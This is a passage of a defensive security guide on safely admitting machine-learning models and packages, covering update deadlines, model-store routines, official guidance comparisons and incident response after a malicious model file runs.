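A team that installed only announced security fixes would miss some fixes and get others late. In January 2025, Keras's developers fixed an unsafe way of loading weights, eleven months after someone reported it, but published no security notice. The official record for the configuration flaw in Transformers appeared 81 days after the fix. A team that installed ordinary releases a week after they came out would have had that fix more than ten weeks before the record existed.

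### A rule for updates

A team can therefore use a different deadline for each kind of release:

| Release | Earliest installation | Latest installation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | After seven days | Within a month | Review the changes to the lock file and run the tests |
| Security fix with a public advisory | Immediately | Within two days, or the same day if attackers are using the flaw | Install the exact version that the advisory names |
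| Apparent security fix without an advisory | After seven days, or sooner if someone has read the changes | Within two weeks | Load strangers' models only in a sandbox until then |
| Package new to the team | Seven days after its first release | No deadline | Confirm the name, owner and source repository |

The deadlines are based on judgement rather than experiment. The "latest" column matters as much as the "earliest" one, because without a deadline it is easy to put off an update forever. For the second row, the advisory should come from a public vulnerability database. An attacker who controls a project can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix in its release notes, and an exception based on those notes would admit it immediately.

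The exception should also cover only the package that needs the fix. In pip, setting `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` lifts the wait for the whole command, including any new indirect dependencies, so the team should add `--no-deps` and handle those dependencies separately. In uv, the `exclude-newer-package` setting can lift the wait for one package. After seven days, the fixed version passes the ordinary wait and the team can remove the exception.

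## Setting up a routine for admitting models and responding to a compromise

A routine for admitting models has to be short, because people skip long checklists when a deadline is close. It also has to leave a record, because someone who learns in June that a model is malicious needs to know who loaded it in March. A lone researcher and a laboratory can follow the same steps, but a laboratory has more people to review each decision, and a bad decision can do it more harm.

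### One researcher with a laptop and a cloud account

A researcher's laptop usually holds too many credentials to be a good place to open unfamiliar files. The minimum precaution is to load a model on the laptop only if it comes from a well-known maker, uses safetensors and needs no custom code. The researcher loads any other model on a temporary cloud machine that holds no keys or private data, then deletes the machine.

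| Order | What to set up | Time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers, with safetensors required and remote code off in every script | 30 minutes |
| 2 | A hub token that can only read, and no unused cloud keys on the laptop | 30 minutes |
| 3 | A script that starts a temporary cloud machine with no cloud permissions of its own | 2 hours |
| 4 | Pinned revisions and a file that records them | 15 minutes |
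| 5 | A lock file and a seven-day wait for new packages | 1 hour |

The first two steps take an hour and protect every later load. The third often fails because the researcher copies cloud keys to the temporary machine to fetch data. Uploading the data from the laptop is safer.

A person working alone has nobody to approve exceptions. Writing down the reason before loading the model helps, and so does asking a colleague to read it. If no colleague is available, the exception should apply only to the temporary machine.

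The record can be a text file in the project's own repository, with one entry per model:

```yaml
- model: big-lab/text-8b
  revision: 9a41c07e...        # full commit identifier
  digests: SHA256SUMS          # one line for every file
  found_through: link on the maker's website
  custom_code: none
  checked: 2026-12-05, A. Khan
  may_run_on: laptop, cloud
  exception: none
```

### A laboratory with a shared cluster

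On a shared cluster, one person's mistake can expose everybody's files and saved logins. The minimum is one machine that downloads and checks models, a read-only store of approved ones, and compute nodes that can't reach model hubs. The laboratory also needs records of who loaded which model, stored on a separate machine.

The order of adoption matters more here than for one person:

1. Search the shared disks for model files and record the owner and digest of each.
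2. Start sending logs to a separate machine, since nobody can create them after an attack.
3. Remove permanent credentials from the compute nodes.
4. Open the store, with the laboratory's most-used models already in it.
5. Block the compute nodes' access to hubs and public package indexes.
6. Add scanning and conversion for pickle files.

If a laboratory closes the network before the store is useful, people will be unable to do their work and will learn to look for ways around the rules.

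Any trained member of staff can approve a safetensors model that has no custom code. A model that includes custom code, fails a scan or requires an unrestricted pickle load needs a decision from a named person outside the project, with a deputy to cover holidays. Nobody should approve their own request. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly requires organizations that use a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protections.

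An exception should cover one digest and one purpose, and expire after, say, three months. The laboratory should record refusals too, so that the next person who wants the model doesn't start again with a different reviewer.

### The internal store, and how people go round it

Jobs load models from the store by path instead of by their name on a hub. A companion guide to the standard, by ETSI (2025), gives the example of a fraud-detection company that stores approved models in an internal repository and uses no others in production. For a laboratory, a folder on the shared disk is enough:

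```
/models/big-lab/text-8b/9a41c07e/
    model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
    ...
    SHA256SUMS
    record.yaml
```

Each model's path includes its revision, so a new version never silently replaces an old one. Only the account that admits models can write to the folder. An attacker who took over that account could reach every user, so the account should be used for nothing else. A weekly job on another machine should check the files against a separate copy of their digests.

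The store protects people only if they use it. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to ensure safe usage?*, Sebastian describes a small shared server where users log in, install the hub's download package and fetch any model they like. Sebastian wanted to prevent accidents, not stop malicious users. One reply suggested setting `HF_ENDPOINT`, the address that Hugging Face's library contacts, to a local proxy that refuses files ending in `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth` or `.pkl`. It also suggested changing `torch.load` to give everyone on the server a warning.

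This would take an afternoon and prevent many accidents, but it leaves several gaps:

| Way round the proxy | Why it works | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing `HF_ENDPOINT` | It is only a setting in the user's session | A firewall that lets only the proxy reach the hub |
| Downloading with `curl` or Git | These programs ignore the setting | The same firewall |
| A pickle file ending in `.ckpt` | The list of refused endings omits it | A list of permitted endings instead |
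| Python files in the repository | The list omits these too | The same list |
| Copying a model from a laptop | The file never passes the proxy | A regular search for unknown model files |
| A private Python installation | The changed `torch.load` isn't in it | Compute nodes without credentials |

The person who suggested the proxy also advised checking that downloads go through it and that the changed `torch.load` still loads users' own training checkpoints.

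Most people who avoid a model store are in a hurry or can't find the model they need. The laboratory should therefore track how long requests take and aim to admit simple models the same day. When the weekly search finds an unknown model in somebody's folder, the laboratory should first ask them why they didn't request it.

### Two models through the whole routine

The two models below are invented. `big-lab/text-8b` is a widely used language model from a large company. It is stored in safetensors format and uses an architecture that Transformers already includes. `shore-lab/seagrass` finds seagrass in aerial photographs and comes from a three-person university group. It has one 400 MB pickle checkpoint, four Python files and 60 downloads.

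The times are estimates of a reviewer's working time, not measurements, and leave out waiting for downloads and replies.

| Step | `big-lab/text-8b` | Minutes | `shore-lab/seagrass` | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could it reach? | Unpublished interviews, which a student will use for training. Require a closed network. | 5 | Public photographs only. Continue. | 5 |
| Publisher and revision | The company's website links to the account. Pin the commit. | 5 | The paper links to the repository, and an author confirms the digest by email. Pin the commit. | 20 |
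| Format | Safetensors. Accept. | 5 | Pickle only, and the authors have no time to convert it. Plan a conversion. | 15 |
| Repository files | No Python files, no `auto_map` entry, an ordinary chat template. Accept. | 10 | 600 lines of Python, including a download from another site. Replace that with a checked local file. | 90 |
| Scan | No pickle file to scan. | 0 | An alert for `getattr`, which only fetches part of a layer. Approve this digest alone. | 20 |
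| Packages | Already installed. | 0 | Nine packages without versions, one of them never used. Remove that one and lock the rest. | 45 |
| First load | Works in a container without network or credentials. Accept. | 10 | The weights-only loader refuses the file. Load it without restriction in a sandbox and save the weights as safetensors. | 60 |
| Decision and record | Admit for general use. | 5 | Admit the new weights and the reviewed code for sandboxed jobs only, for three months. | 15 |
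| **Total** | | **40** | | **270** |

The second model takes nearly seven times as long, mostly because of its Python code. Reviewing the code doesn't make it safe enough to run with credentials, so it still has to run in the sandbox. If the model's authors had agreed to upload safetensors, the reviewer would have saved about an hour on the scan and conversion.

By these estimates, a laboratory that admits 40 models of the first kind and five of the second in a year spends about 49 hours, or six working days, admitting them. The five difficult models take almost half of that time.

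Someone who only wants to try the seagrass model once can skip most of the review. They can run the whole repository on a temporary machine that holds only public photographs, copy out the resulting images and delete the machine. The whole process might take 45 minutes. The code is worth reviewing once the laboratory wants to use the model regularly or with private data.

### What official guidance asks for

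The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives the most specific government advice on model files. It updated its guidance in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency. ETSI's standard is broader. The UK government plans to align its code of practice with the ETSI standard, according to WiredGov.

NIST, the US standards agency, has offered less guidance so far. In January it published an outline of the security controls it proposes for predictive AI systems (NIST, 2026), and planned a full draft by the middle of the year. In October the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline. (The new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile*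 (2025), which applies the agency's general security framework to AI, is a preliminary draft.

| Topic | Australian guidance | ETSI's standard and guide | NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | Formats that can't run code and weights-only loading, "where possible" | The standard names no format | Inputs only in approved formats, with none named |
| Scanning | Model scanners, after users have assessed them | The guide suggests scanning models for serialization attacks, meaning malicious code in saved files | General scanning for flaws and malicious code |
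| Provenance | Digests, signatures, bills of materials, a registry of approved versions | An inventory, an audit trail, and digests from developers who share models | Checks on where components come from and whether they are authentic |
| Isolation | Quarantine for outside data | Separate environments for development, with minimal permissions | Isolated processes, minimal permissions, measures against data theft |
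| Packages | Digests or signatures, malware scans, a bill of materials, security patches | The guide suggests fixing critical flaws within 48 hours and low-risk ones within 30 days | Scanning and integrity checks |

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements that an auditor can test, with one chapter on model supply chains. Each requirement has one of three levels, the lowest of which applies to every AI system, including internal tools. SC Media reports that OWASP has also recommended using safetensors instead of pickle, and using scanners that hold back a new adapter (a small addition to a model's weights) until a person has reviewed it.

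The clearest disagreement is over isolation. The Australian guidance recommends quarantining outside data on separate systems and testing it there, but for models it recommends only checking them on retrieval and monitoring them afterwards. This omission looks like an oversight. A laboratory should quarantine models as well as data, because a pickle file can run code far more easily than most datasets can.

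The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests pruning or further training to disrupt malware hidden in a model's weights. This may damage the hidden data, but it can't protect against code that runs during loading, because the user has to load the model before pruning or training it.

The 48 hours in ETSI's guide match a two-day limit for urgent security fixes to packages. Neither ETSI's standard nor the Australian guidance includes a waiting period before installing ordinary releases, although most of the malicious packages in recent attacks would have disappeared during one.

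Research groups also fall outside much of this guidance. ETSI's standard isn't designed for academics who build and test systems they won't deploy. NIST's outline assumes an organization already has a moderate set of security controls, and the Australian guidance is for large organizations and government. Yet a malicious file does the same damage whether or not anyone plans to deploy the model. OWASP's lowest level is probably the best starting point for a small group that wants an outside checklist.

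None of the documents from Australia, ETSI or NIST includes measurements of how well its recommendations work. The Australian guidance cites "research from 2025" for some of its warnings without naming it, and states that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify. ETSI mostly refers to other guidance, and NIST links its controls to a catalogue of known attacks.

OWASP makes more use of incidents. Its verification standard comes with notes on the attacks that each requirement addresses, and OWASP (2026) says it based its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications on thousands of real cases. Supply chain risks fell from third to fourth on that list because another risk moved ahead, which doesn't mean that supply chain attacks became rarer. According to Invicti, a security company, the experts' vote and the incident data disagreed in places. Incidents can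 show that a threat is real, but measuring how much a control helps would require comparing organizations with and without it.

### When a malicious artifact has run

HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised. The same assumption is sensible for any machine where a model has run hostile code with access to credentials. The steps below extend HiddenLayer's advice to research machines and clusters.

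**1. Disconnect the machine.** Unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi, or use the cloud provider's firewall to block all inbound and outbound traffic. On a cluster, stop new jobs on the affected node. Leave the machine switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. Don't log in to anything from it. Tell the institution's security team immediately, before starting the cleanup.

**2. Preserve evidence.** Record when the model was loaded, which user loaded it, and its repository and revision. Take a snapshot of the disk, and of the memory if someone knows how. Keep the artifact in an encrypted archive with its digest, and don't open it again to see what it does.

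A machine may be compromised even if it has no suspicious files. The fake Privacy Filter's malware created a scheduled task to start its main program, then deleted the task two seconds later.

**3. Revoke credentials from a clean device.** A person working alone should do this before copying the disk, because attackers can start using stolen keys within hours and the disk can be copied later.

After a compromise, responders should first secure accounts that give access to others, such as email, the password manager and the organization's login system. They should then revoke cloud keys, hub and GitHub tokens, keys for remote logins and tokens for publishing packages, since an old key may still work after a new one is created. They should also end all open sessions when changing passwords, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker in without the password or a second login step.

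The list can be long. Infosecurity Magazine cites data from the security company KELA on 347 million credentials from about 3.9 million infected machines, or roughly 89 per machine.

The group should next check what the attacker did with the credentials by looking for new users or keys in the cloud account, unexpected computing jobs, and changes to the group's own models and code since the untrusted model was loaded.

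**4. Find other affected machines.** The store's records show who loaded an approved model. For copies outside the store, search the disks by digest. Hashing every file would take days on a large cluster, so search first for files of exactly the right size:

```bash
find /home /scratch -type f -size 419430400c \
    -exec sha256sum {} + | grep "$digest"
```

This search finds renamed copies, including those in download caches, but misses altered ones. Altered copies may still contact the same address, as the two versions of the fake Privacy Filter's script did, so the team should also search its network logs for every address the malware contacted and block those addresses.

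**5. Rebuild.** The team should erase the machine and reinstall it from a trusted source, which HiddenLayer recommends over trying to remove the malware. They should restore data from backups, but reinstall programs and packages from the lock file.

Anything the machine wrote after loading the model is suspect, including converted weights, container images and published packages. Responders should check the model store against the separate copy of its digests. They should return any altered model to an earlier version and test that version before use, as ETSI's guide suggests for a poisoned model.

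**6. Report the artifact to the hub.** The report should include the repository's name, the revision, the file's digest and a short description of what the file did. It can be sent as soon as somebody is free, since other people may still be downloading the model. The group should also warn anyone who uses its own models or packages. If the attacker could have reached personal data, the institution may be legally required to report the incident, often within 72 hours under EU law.

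### Which logs must already exist

Most of these steps depend on information that the team can't collect afterwards. The fake Privacy Filter's malware tried to disable two Windows features that inspect and record what programs do, so logs kept only on the affected machine may be incomplete. The team needs to copy logs to another machine as events happen and prevent ordinary users from changing them there.

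| Log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model loads: user, machine, time and path | Who else ran this model? |
| Downloads from hubs and package indexes | Which revision arrived, and when? |
| Outgoing connections and address lookups | Did the malware reach its owner, and from which machines? |
| Programs started on each machine | What ran after the load? |
| Activity in the cloud account | Has anyone used the stolen keys? |
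| Changes to the group's repositories and packages | Did the attacker publish anything in its name? |

The group also needs a list of which credentials are on which machine, without the secrets themselves. Otherwise, somebody has to reconstruct it from memory during the attack.

On a cluster, the script that starts each job can record the model with one command, before any untrusted code runs:

```bash
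logger --server logs.example.org --tag model-load \
    "user=$USER host=$(hostname) model=$MODEL_PATH"
```

The path includes the revision, so the digests can be looked up in the store's records. A lone researcher can manage with the record file, the cloud provider's activity log and the security history of their hub and GitHub accounts.

A year is a reasonable time to keep these logs, because two of the malicious models found in 2025 had been on Hugging Face for over eight months.

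ETSI's standard requires organizations to test their incident plans as well as write them. A laboratory can run a test in an hour by choosing a harmless model from the store and asking someone to list every machine that loaded it in the past month, then revoke a test key from a different device. If that person can't complete the list, the laboratory knows which log to fix first.
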